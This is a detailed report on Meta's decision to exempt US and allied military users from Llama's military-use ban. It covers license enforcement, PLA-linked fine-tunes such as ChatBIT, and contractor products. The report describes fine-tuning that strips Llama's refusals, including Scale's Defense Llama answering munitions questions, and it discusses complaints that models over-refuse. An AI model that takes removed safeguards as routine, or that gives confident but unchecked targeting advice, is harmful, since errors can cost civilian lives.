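# Meta's November 2024 decision to permit US national security use of Llama

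## Llama's ban on military use and the limits of enforcing it

On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies working on defense and national security, and the private contractors supporting them, could use Llama, Meta's family of large language models. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril among Meta's partners in the effort. Meta's published terms for Llama still prohibited military use, as they had since the first version appeared in 2023.

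### Downloading Llama and accepting its license

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights or parameters, which store what it has learned. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main products on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can log a request, block it, or close the customer's account. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, even without an internet connection.

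Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples to alter what it knows or how it answers, and it costs very little compared with the original training. LMSYS built *Vicuna* (2023), a capable chatbot, by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, at a training cost of around $300.

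Meta calls this way of releasing models "open source". The Open Source Initiative rejects the label in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, partly because Meta restricts what people may use the model for.

Those restrictions bind users through a contract, the Llama Community License, which Meta reissues for each version. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), the newest when Clegg made the announcement, a person accepts the terms by clicking a button or by using the model. The license grants free rights to copy, modify and distribute Llama, but the user must follow the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP), a separate list of prohibited uses. The AUP is "incorporated by reference" into the license, so breaching it breaches the contract. Meta may terminate the license for a breach, and the user must then stop using Llama and delete it.

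*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. It found that only six of the 30, including Meta, explicitly prohibited content related to weapons.

### What the military clause prohibits

Item 2(a) of Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for materials or activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting defense articles and services. The item appears under a heading about activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The list also includes guns and illegal weapons, including weapon development (item 2(b)), and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery (item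 2(d)). Users agree not to use Llama for any of these purposes and not to "allow others to use" it for them. A software firm that built a Llama tool for an army would therefore break the contract even if it never ran the tool itself.

The word "including", which joins the clause's heading to its list, grammatically allows two readings. The list may name subjects that Meta has already judged dangerous, in which case the clause bans every military use, even a program that sorts an air base's mail. Alternatively, the heading may be the rule and the list a set of examples, in which case a military use breaks the policy only if it presents a risk of death or injury.

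Meta has acted on the broad reading. The best evidence is its treatment of the neighboring item on critical infrastructure, which is listed under the same heading and linked to it by the same word. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta gives the example of an electric utility that wants to use Llama to help manage the grid of a city called Burlington, and says the AUP prohibits it. Meta does not address whether this particular use would endanger anyone. The FAQ does allow an infrastructure company to use Llama for work unrelated to operating the infrastructure, so the ban depends on what the model is used for, not on who uses it. Meta was even stricter about China's armed forces, discussed below, when an executive described any use by them as a violation.

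Journalists also read the clause broadly. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) wrote in Fortune that Llama's license ruled out military applications, with no qualification about bodily harm. The broad reading also makes better sense of the November announcement. One of Clegg's examples was the software company Oracle's project to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and it is doubtful that such work needed permission under the narrow reading.

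The ban on military use predates the AUP. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which governed the first generation of models in early 2023, allowed only non-commercial research and separately prohibited use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". That prohibition was not qualified by a heading about bodily harm. Meta introduced the present wording with Llama 2, which anyone could use commercially and whose license gives a release date of 18 July 2023. The clause in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* is repeated word for word in the policies for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

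Meta changed the wording once before Clegg's announcement. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from September 2024, extended the clause to materials and activities subject to two US statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. It also added a ban on removing usage restrictions or safety measures from the model. Both changes tightened the rules, which Meta loosened for the US government six weeks later.

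### Why Meta can do little about a breach

Meta can enforce the clause only if it learns that somebody has broken it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can search the requests it receives, but Meta's FAQ states that once a developer has downloaded Llama, Meta has no access to the model's inputs or outputs unless the developer sends them to Meta or publishes them. Cloud providers that rent out Llama, such as Amazon and Microsoft, may impose their own terms, but enforcement would then fall to the provider.

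Meta therefore relies on other people to report violations, and the AUP gives an email address for doing so. Someone may report a public website that uses Llama to run a scam, but a violation on a military network is much less likely to be reported, because the people who know about it are the ones committing it.

If Meta receives a report of a violation, it can terminate the license, but it cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer, and the user who broke the agreement is responsible for deleting the files. Safeguards inside the model don't help much either. Developers often train a model to refuse requests that their policies prohibit, and Klyman notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 through such training correspond closely to its AUP. Meta listed those risks as criminal activity, hateful and harmful activity, and unqualified professional advice, and did not include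 military work. A user with the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove refusals.

Meta's remaining option is to sue, but the Llama 3.2 license gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, and a judgment there would probably achieve little against a military institute in Beijing. Meta's claim might fail even against a defendant within reach. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright largely does not cover model weights, which makes it unclear whether there is anything to license. If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta would have to rely on contract law alone, and a person who got the files from a third party could plausibly argue that they never agreed to a contract with Meta. They also found that, apart from suspending accounts, no model developer had tried to enforce its terms of use through monetary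 penalties or injunctions. Suspension is not an option for a developer whose users need no account.

The clause still had some effect. Klyman points out that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it. A US defense contractor has lawyers who read licenses, and it could lose its reputation and government contracts. The ban therefore mostly restricted the firms and agencies that Meta later exempted, and did little to restrict a foreign military that did not care about Meta's permission.

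### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama. The researchers had described ChatBIT in a Chinese defense journal that June.

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has six authors. Three work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, one in its Military Science Information Research Center and the other in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The paper is about open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material and is unrelated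 to open-source software. The authors argue that general-purpose language models invent facts too often for this work. They therefore collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, assembled them into a military dataset and fine-tuned a Llama model on it.

Accounts differ on which Llama model the researchers used. Reuters named Llama 2 13B, and some commentary still repeated this in 2025, including RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* named Llama-13B, a first-generation model, which is almost certainly right. The paper's abstract gives "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals Meta used only for the first generation. Pomfret and Pang date the model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. The paper also compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, an LMSYS chatbot that also descends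 from the first LLaMA.

The press coverage missed that if ChatBIT is built on the first LLaMA, the original license governs it. That license bans use for military purposes outright, so ChatBIT's developers could not rely on the narrow reading of the later clause.

Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90%" as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the figure is easily misread as ChatBIT's own score. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), the China analyst Sunny Cheung traced it to Vicuna, which ChatBIT outperformed. The figure is wrong even for Vicuna, because LMSYS had claimed that Vicuna reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4. LMSYS had used GPT-4 to judge 80 pairs of answers and called the exercise "fun and non-scientific".

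Zhang and colleagues report a more modest result in their abstract. They scored ChatBIT and Vicuna on military questions with BLEU and ROUGE, standard measures of how far a model's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. ChatBIT came out 2.4 points ahead on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points ahead on three versions of ROUGE. Its lead is unsurprising, since it was fine-tuned on military dialogues and Vicuna is a general chatbot. Overlap in wording is also a poor test of accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues had set out to improve. Cheung relays a more telling example from the paper, in which ChatBIT described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna got it wrong, though the researchers chose which examples to include.

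Besides ChatBIT, Reuters found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. According to Cheung, Llama chose the settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program that learned by trial and error adjusted tactics from moment to moment. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent. This work did fall under the AUP, and because its purpose was to win air combat, it broke the military clause on either reading. Cheung also describes a project at the arms manufacturer NORINCO, where researchers explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

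Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that Meta had not authorized the PLA to use its models for any purpose and that any such use violated the AUP. A spokesperson also told Reuters, in a statement printed in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. LLaMA-13B was old by then, but the electronic warfare paper used a later model, and the license could not physically stop the same researchers from downloading a newer one.

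The 100,000 dialogues used to train ChatBIT supplemented the roughly one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B. Open-weight models are attractive because developers get this expensive initial training for free. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens on which developers train most models. That objection is weak because ChatBIT built on Meta's earlier training, and Vicuna needed even fewer conversations.

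None of this establishes that Chinese forces used ChatBIT. The ChatBIT paper does not specify whether the model had been put into service, and it describes extending the model to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions only as a future plan. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities or computing power, and neither the researchers nor China's defense ministry replied to questions. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a June 2025 report from the security company Recorded Future, judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with generative AI models, some of them foreign, and that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. By Meta's own account of what it can see, the company would have no way of checking whether any of this work used Llama.

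## Who was exempted, and in what form

### The announcement of 4 November 2024

In the November announcement, Clegg named 14 companies that would bring Llama to US government agencies, and his wording left room for others.

Of the 14 companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM provide the computers or software that an agency can run the model on. Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte are consultancies that build systems for government clients. Databricks and Snowflake sell software for storing and analyzing data, and Scale AI prepares data for training models. The other four are defense companies. Lockheed Martin makes fighter jets and missiles, Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons, Palantir sells software for analyzing military and intelligence data, and Leidos supplies technology services to defense agencies.

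Clegg suggested that language models could help with logistics and planning, tracking terrorist financing, and cyber defense. Some of the work in the post had never needed an exception, such as the tools Deloitte was building for agencies and nonprofits that work in education and small business. Scale AI clearly did need one, because it was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which would break the military clause on either reading. Clegg described this work as already under way, so Meta had presumably allowed it before telling the public.

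Clegg's post never mentions the AUP or the military clause. Someone who read only the post would take it for news about business partnerships and would not learn that Meta's own terms prohibited much of the work. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the clause and reports that Meta was making an exception to it. Deccan Herald also called the move an exception, and attributed to Meta the statement that agencies could use Llama "for military purposes", a phrase that does not appear in the post.

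### A permission outside the license

Meta did not add an exception for the US government to the published military clause. Its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) took effect on 5 April 2025, five months after the announcement. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still has the clause at item 2(a), in the wording Meta adopted for Llama 3.2, with no exception for any government.

The exception therefore exists outside the license, whose text does not mention it. A company can generally agree not to enforce a contract term against a particular party, so Meta can let the US Army do something that it still forbids other users to do.

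It is less clear how an agency or contractor obtains the permission. Clegg's post reads like a general grant to all US agencies and the contractors supporting them. On that reading, a small firm with an Army contract could start using Llama on 4 November without contacting Meta, and Meta would struggle to sue it because the post had publicly invited such use. But in its FAQ, Meta tells any government agency or government partner whose intended use is against the license or the AUP to email a detailed request, which Meta considers "on a case-by-case basis". NDTV's report fits this narrower version somewhat better, since it said Meta was making Llama available to "more than a dozen" agencies and contractors.

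Perhaps Clegg announced whom Meta was willing to admit, and the FAQ explains how to apply. A careful contractor would write to Meta in any case. In a dispute, a court would start from the license, which prohibits military use. A blog post that never mentions the license would be a weaker defense than a letter from Meta.

The FAQ is also broader than the announcement in that it invites requests from researchers, academic institutions and any "other entity", without limiting them to particular countries. Meta could therefore permit military use by someone it had never publicly named.

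### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta does not appear to have published the terms of any permission it has granted, so outsiders cannot tell how long a permission lasts, whether Meta can withdraw it, or whether it automatically covers later versions of Llama.

It is also unclear which prohibitions Meta lifted. The press described an exception to the military clause, but military work could breach several other items in Llama's acceptable use policy. Item 2(b) covers weapon development. Item 1(g) bans creating malicious code or anything else that could disable a computer system, which would rule out most offensive cyber operations. Item 3(a) bans disinformation, which armed forces sometimes use to deceive an enemy. Item 1(h) bans removing safety measures, which may include fine-tuning Llama to stop refusing military questions.

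The heading above the military clause, item 2(a), also bans activities that risk death or bodily harm, so the scope of the exception depends on whether Meta waived the heading too. If Meta waived only item 2(a), an air force could use Llama to sort its mail or summarize repair manuals, but not to choose targets for an air strike. If Meta also waived the heading, or waived the whole AUP, targeting would be allowed unless the permission excluded it separately. Meta's public statements are compatible with both readings.

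The permission appears to be broad. According to NDTV, Meta would not have a say in how US agencies or their partners used Llama. A spokesperson said that countries using AI for national security were responsible for deploying it ethically and in line with international law. Clegg had written the same, citing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of principles that the United States and many of its allies support. Meta seems to decide who may use Llama for military work and then let them decide how to use it, though it may still have written limits into individual permissions.

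Clegg used the phrase "responsible and ethical uses" to describe partners' projects that Meta had chosen to publicize. He did not present it as a condition that an agency must meet.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* scored Meta's disclosures about Llama 4 against 100 indicators. It gave Meta credit for publishing a list of prohibited uses, but none for disclosing its largest government contracts, how it enforces the AUP, or whether the AUP varies between regions. The missing contracts prove little, because an agency can download Llama for free and may never sign a contract with Meta. The score for regional differences is more informative, because a developer could earn that point just by stating that no differences exist, and Meta's exception for selected countries is such a difference. Meta has named the countries but has not explained how the rules for them differ from the published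 policy.

### The allied countries

Clegg's post referred to America's "closest allies" without naming any. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company was also making Llama available to similar agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Together with the United States, these countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership. NDTV pointed out that Israel was not on the list.

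Meta announced a second extension on 23 September 2025. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, by Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. It also confirmed that the other Five Eyes countries and their private partners had had access since late 2024. Like Clegg, Kaplan did not mention the AUP. Galvin's Euronews report on the extension, *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama*, noted that Meta's terms still prohibited military use.

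Kaplan presumably used "NATO" to mean the alliance's own bodies, such as its headquarters and agencies. France, Germany and Italy are NATO members, and he would have had no reason to list them separately if "NATO" already covered every member's armed forces. The same reasoning applies to the EU institutions. On this reading, Poland and Spain, which belong to both organizations, did not gain access for their national militaries.

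Kaplan named 19 companies that would help bring Llama to the allies. Twelve had been on Clegg's list, counting Accenture, whose US federal subsidiary Clegg had named. The seven new ones were the chip designer AMD, Google Cloud, Ask Sage, C3 AI, Circus, Cyberspatial and EdgeRunner AI. Deloitte and Leidos were on Clegg's list but not Kaplan's. Their omission does not show that they had stopped using Llama, because Kaplan was listing companies that would serve foreign agencies rather than the US agencies Clegg had covered, and his list ended with "and others".

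Kaplan described the extensions as a "step-by-step approach" and said Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". The US government therefore has some influence over which foreign militaries Meta exempts, though Kaplan did not say whether it can veto a country. Meta does not appear to have added any countries since.

### The General Services Administration's arrangement

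The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, announced an arrangement with Meta one day before the September extension, and the two are easily confused. The arrangement covers every federal department and agency under GSA's OneGov program, which replaces separate negotiations by each agency with a single one.

Llama is free, so there was no price to negotiate. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) says the General Services Administration concentrated on checking that Llama meets federal requirements. It mentions the earlier access for national security agencies as a separate step.

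GSA was checking whether the government's rules allow agencies to use Llama, whereas the exception determines whether Meta's rules do. An agency summarizing letters from the public needs only GSA's approval, since the AUP never prohibited such work, but an Army office planning troop movements also needs Meta's exception. The GSA arrangement did not change the AUP, and neither GSA nor Meta mentioned the policy when announcing the arrangement. The ban on operating critical infrastructure therefore still applies to civilian agencies, unless Meta lifted it in an unpublished permission. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many federal dams, could not safely assume that GSA's approval allowed it to use Llama to control one.

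The arrangement may have lapsed since. GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated on 25 November 2026, lists offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI but none from Meta. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which GSA now uses in place of "AI".) But the page is a guide to buying products, so it might not include a free model even if the arrangement were still in force.

### One logistics tool in three countries

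Under Meta's broad reading, the military clause prohibits a version of Llama fine-tuned to read an army's fuel and repair records and draft a weekly supply plan. This is true even if the tool does not control vehicles or weapons and officers review each plan before acting on it.

A US contractor building a Llama tool for the US Army has been able to rely on the exception since 4 November 2024. Clegg's examples included logistics and planning. The main uncertainty is whether the contractor must first apply to Meta by email.

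Before 23 September 2025, the French armed forces ministry would have needed individual permission from Meta to use the same tool. Kaplan's announcement then made France eligible. It presumably also covers French contractors, since he said Meta was expanding the access it had given to the Five Eyes governments and their private partners.

Kaplan did not address another restriction that affects the French case. Under the Llama 4 policy, Meta does not license the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. The restriction may not apply to a ministry, which is neither an individual nor a company, but it does apply to a French software firm that the ministry hires. Unless Meta has waived this rule too, the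 firm would have to build the tool on an older, text-only model such as Llama 3.3.

Meta says in its FAQ that companies based outside the EU may sell products there that contain its multimodal models, and that EU customers may use them. An American firm could therefore build a product for European customers on Llama 4. A policy meant to give European allies access to Llama may favor American contractors over European ones, at least for the newest Llama models.

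The Polish defense ministry would need individual permission from Meta to build the tool, because Meta has not named Poland, even though NATO staff could run an identical tool at the alliance's headquarters. If the ministry bought the finished product from the US contractor instead, the contractor would need Meta's permission for the sale, because the announced exception covers contractors' work for US agencies.

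### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model to which none of these distinctions apply. It belongs to Muse, Meta's newer family of models. According to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, the model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it to run on users' own machines. Hugging Face gives the model's license as Apache 2.0 and mentions no separate use policy.

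Apache 2.0 is a widely used open-source license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the licensed material for any purpose. Its conditions mostly concern keeping copyright notices, marking changes and handling patents, and it contains no list of prohibited uses. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source advocacy group OpenUK, called the license "markedly different" from Llama's because it has no commercial restrictions. She added that Muse Glimmer is not fully open source, since Meta released the weights but not the training data or code.

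The Polish ministry could build its supply tool on Muse Glimmer without asking Meta, and a French firm could do so regardless of its location. The Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT could also use the model without breaching Meta's license. US export controls and sanctions may still restrict some users, but Meta no longer has a contractual objection. Less than a year earlier, it had planned to consult the US government before letting even another ally use Llama for defense. Llama remains under its old terms, so a military user that Meta has not exempted can use Muse Glimmer but not Llama.

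Meta did not extend these terms to its larger model. On 15 October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model uses the company's own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. The announcement does not mention military use or any exception for governments. Clegg's and Kaplan's announcements covered only Llama, so if the Muse Model License restricts military use, the governments they named would need new permission from Meta.

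## What contractors and the military did with Llama

Most of what the public knows about Llama's military use comes from companies that sell tools built on it. These companies describe in some detail what their tools are for, but seldom report how well the tools work.

### The uses Meta named in 2024

Clegg wrote that Oracle's maintenance tool would help technicians diagnose faults faster and get aircraft back into service, but he named no aircraft, military unit or measured saving. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on their secure clouds for sensitive government data. IBM supplied it through watsonx, its AI software, to national security agencies that manage their own data centers. Clegg did not say what those agencies used the hosted models for. In September 2025, Meta (2025) added in *How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI* that Amazon and Snowflake were expanding the military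 branches' access to Llama on highly sensitive networks. Meta did not identify the networks.

Lockheed Martin builds and runs AI systems with an in-house set of tools called the AI Factory. On the day of Clegg's post, Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that its engineers had added Llama to one of these tools, LMText Navigator. It said more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using LMText Navigator to generate code, analyze data and help with business processes.

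Lockheed Martin started using Llama well before Meta announced the exception. It introduced LMText Navigator to its US workforce on 8 October 2024, four weeks before the announcement. In a talk, Lockheed's Thomas Vander Wal dated the company's first use of Llama even earlier. According to Sehringer's *Lessons Learned Building an AI Factory from Lockheed Martin*, the company deployed its first foundation model, based on Llama 2, in 2023.

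Whether this early work broke the military clause depends on what the employees did with the model. Lockheed could draft office memos with Llama, but writing software for a fighter jet would fall under the clause and probably ITAR. Lockheed said the tool speeds up the development and production of "capabilities for our national security customers", which sounds like more than office work. Meta may have given the company permission privately.

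One later project was plainly military. Meta says engineers at Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, used Llama to create a virtual expert on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government flight simulation system. The tool helped software engineers with little experience of the system understand it and write compatible code more quickly. Llama is now one of many models at Lockheed. Sehringer counts 42 models running on the company's own computers, and Lockheed has also brought in IBM's Granite models.

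### Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen

Clegg listed Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen as partners without describing any use by them. Later reports fill the gap unevenly.

Booz Allen's documented project is civilian. In April 2025 it and Meta put Space Llama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, on the International Space Station. According to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025), the system is meant to find information in technical documents without an internet connection, so that the crew depends less on paper manuals and instructions from the ground. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April found the system "fully functional". This use probably did not need Meta's national security exception, but Booz Allen also promotes Space Llama, combined with its own software, for remote battlefields,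 submarines and aircraft.

Anduril's known work with Llama is part of a separate program, in which Anduril and Meta are developing headsets for soldiers. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Anduril and Meta’s quest to make smart glasses for warfare* (2026) reports that Anduril was testing Llama for the headsets alongside Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

Palantir's use of Llama is the least documented of the three. The closest link is Legion Intelligence, a start-up that supplies Llama to US Special Operations Command. Intelligence Community News' *Legion Intelligence partners with Palantir* describes a project to connect Legion's platform with Palantir's software in the command's Mission Command System. This does not show that Palantir uses Llama, because Legion's platform can also run other models.

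Palantir's better-known projects use other companies' models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models in 2026 for a new product that lets government agencies customize a model and run it on networks isolated from the internet. Nemotron is a family of open models, so Palantir picked a direct competitor to Llama for the kind of work Meta had promoted Llama to do.

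### Defense Llama

The best-documented military product based on Llama is Defense Llama, which Scale AI announced on the same day as Clegg's post. The post mentioned Scale's fine-tuning work but didn't name the product. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) gives the example of a planner who asks how an enemy would attack a US base and then explores ways to counter the attack.

Scale built the model on Llama 3. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained why the ordinary model was not enough. Developers train commercial models to refuse questions about warfare, which Tadross considered sensible for a product that anyone can use. But Scale found that models still refused when officials with training and approval used them on the Pentagon's secure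 networks. Tadross said an officer who asks for help during an exercise and is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop closed.

Scale trained Llama further with supervised fine-tuning on material that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the rules that limit how armed forces may fight), and policies meant to match the Pentagon's guidelines for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. It also applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which moves the model toward the kind of response people say they would have preferred. Scale used this mainly to adjust the tone, taking examples from the intelligence community's style guides because officers would not have confidence in answers that read like social media posts.

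Scale has not said how often the finished model still refuses requests, or which ones it is supposed to refuse. Meta's rule against removing safety measures did not yet cover Llama 3, but the military clause did.

Officials can use Defense Llama only through Donovan, Scale's AI platform, in computing environments that the US government controls. DefenseScoop reported that military and national security officials were already working with the model in several classified environments. Tadross would not name the networks or units. A Scale spokesperson said the model could be integrated into command and control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems.

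Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop alongside another company's model, which the article does not name. He asked both which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The other model returned an apology stating that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama produced a long answer listing factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from the civilians. When he asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, the other model refused again, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs about missiles, cyber warfare, terrorist groups and naval forces.

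The question about Iran is good evidence for Tadross's complaint, because a model that refuses to answer it withholds information that any newspaper reader could find. The demonstration is much weaker evidence that Defense Llama gives good advice. Scale chose the questions and the competitor, and the comparison tested whether each model would answer, but nobody independently checked the answers. Tadross also did not show how the original Llama 3 would have responded, so viewers could not tell how much difference the extra training had made.

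Scale also had a working military product before Meta publicly permitted one, which is awkward for Meta. DefenseScoop reported on the day of the announcement that Scale had configured and fine-tuned the model "over the last year". Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, already had access. Meta had released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so Scale must have spent the first months of that period on training data or other models.

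The Intercept instead places Scale's use of Llama 3 after the policy change. DefenseScoop's account is more credible because it is based on an interview with a Scale executive who demonstrated the finished model that same Monday. Scale says it developed Defense Llama in collaboration with Meta, and its announcement quotes Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner. Meta therefore knew about the work, but the permission that covered it is not public.

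### The advertised answer on choosing a bomb

Weeks after the launch, The Intercept asked munitions and targeting experts to assess an example Scale was using on its website to advertise Defense Llama. The example shows a user asking which JDAMs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The reply suggests three guided bombs, ranging from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

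Trevor Ball, a former US Army explosive ordnance disposal technician, found factual errors in the reply. It gave the wrong version of a warhead and referred to a 500-pound bomb for penetrating hard targets, a weapon the United States does not have. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, said the reply mixed up features of different bombs. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer who had helped plan strikes against Islamic State, said it "completely fails" to find the right weapon for the target while minimizing civilian deaths.

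The experts thought the question was bad too. The user asked for JDAMs and for the building's destruction, which ruled out the munitions that forces generally choose to limit collateral damage. The user also described the building only as concrete, and Ball considered any advice on that basis worthless. Jenzen-Jones doubted that a specialist would ever ask such a question, and thought the answer was more dangerous if the user was an analyst without weapons training, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes.

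Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the example was hypothetical and meant only to show that a model customized for defense can respond to military questions. Horniak called it "ridiculous" to treat the example as the output of a deployed model trained on relevant material. Scale then added a small caption, "for demo purposes only". The company did not answer when The Intercept asked whether the Pentagon was using the tool as the advertisement showed, and Meta declined to comment.

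The criticism undermines Scale's marketing, which promised "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses" but used an example answer that experts found full of mistakes. Horniak's defense weakens the marketing further in one respect, because an invented example is not evidence that the product is accurate.

But The Intercept could not test the deployed tool, which is closed to the public, and its experts assessed only a picture on a website. Tadross's live demonstration used a similar scenario but left the type of munition open, which avoids one of their objections. DefenseScoop did not print the tool's full answer, so outsiders cannot check it for the same errors. Bryant told The Intercept that no US targeting unit was using a language model like this to choose weapons. He may well be right, but he had retired, and Scale has kept its users' names secret.

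Scale has since dropped the name. Its product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offers "custom LLMs for defense" that still use Llama 3 and are still available only in Donovan. Scale says it tests the models on benchmarks it created for the Defense Department, but the page gives no scores.

### Other tools in the armed forces

Meta has also worked directly with the Army. In September 2025 Kaplan described a pilot with the Combined Arms Support Command, the Army's logistics training organization, to show how AI and augmented or virtual reality can speed up routine repairs. Oracle's tool for aircraft technicians has a similar aim. Kaplan presented the pilot as an example of military use of Llama but reported no results and did not explain what Llama does in it.

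Special Operations Command has gone beyond a pilot. In July 2025 Legion Intelligence launched SOFchat, a generative AI platform, for personnel across the command, who use it for tasks such as mission planning and intelligence analysis. Meta claims that SOFchat lets special operations forces produce intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. It does not say who measured this, or whether the time includes checking the reports for errors. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from Llama. Legion Intelligence's *Legion Secures Contract Extension with USSOCOM* mentions Llama for "on-premises and austere environments", meaning the command's own computers and places with poor infrastructure, but the command also uses Legion's platform in the cloud.

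Another start-up, EdgeRunner AI, built a Llama-based model for ordinary laptops. Meta says the model can help troops identify safe places to land aircraft, translate languages, and calculate how much food and water they need.

EdgeRunner soon showed how easily a contractor can change models. A month after Meta praised the company's work, *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) presented a military model that the company had built on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. EdgeRunner fine-tuned it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5, at the time one of OpenAI's best models, on four sets of military questions. EdgeRunner's much smaller model did about as well or better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The result needs some caution because the company wrote the test questions and keeps them secret. Llama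 appears in the paper only as the basis of the model that graded the answers. EdgeRunner's software can run many models, and some customers may still use Llama.

### Llama's place among the Pentagon's suppliers

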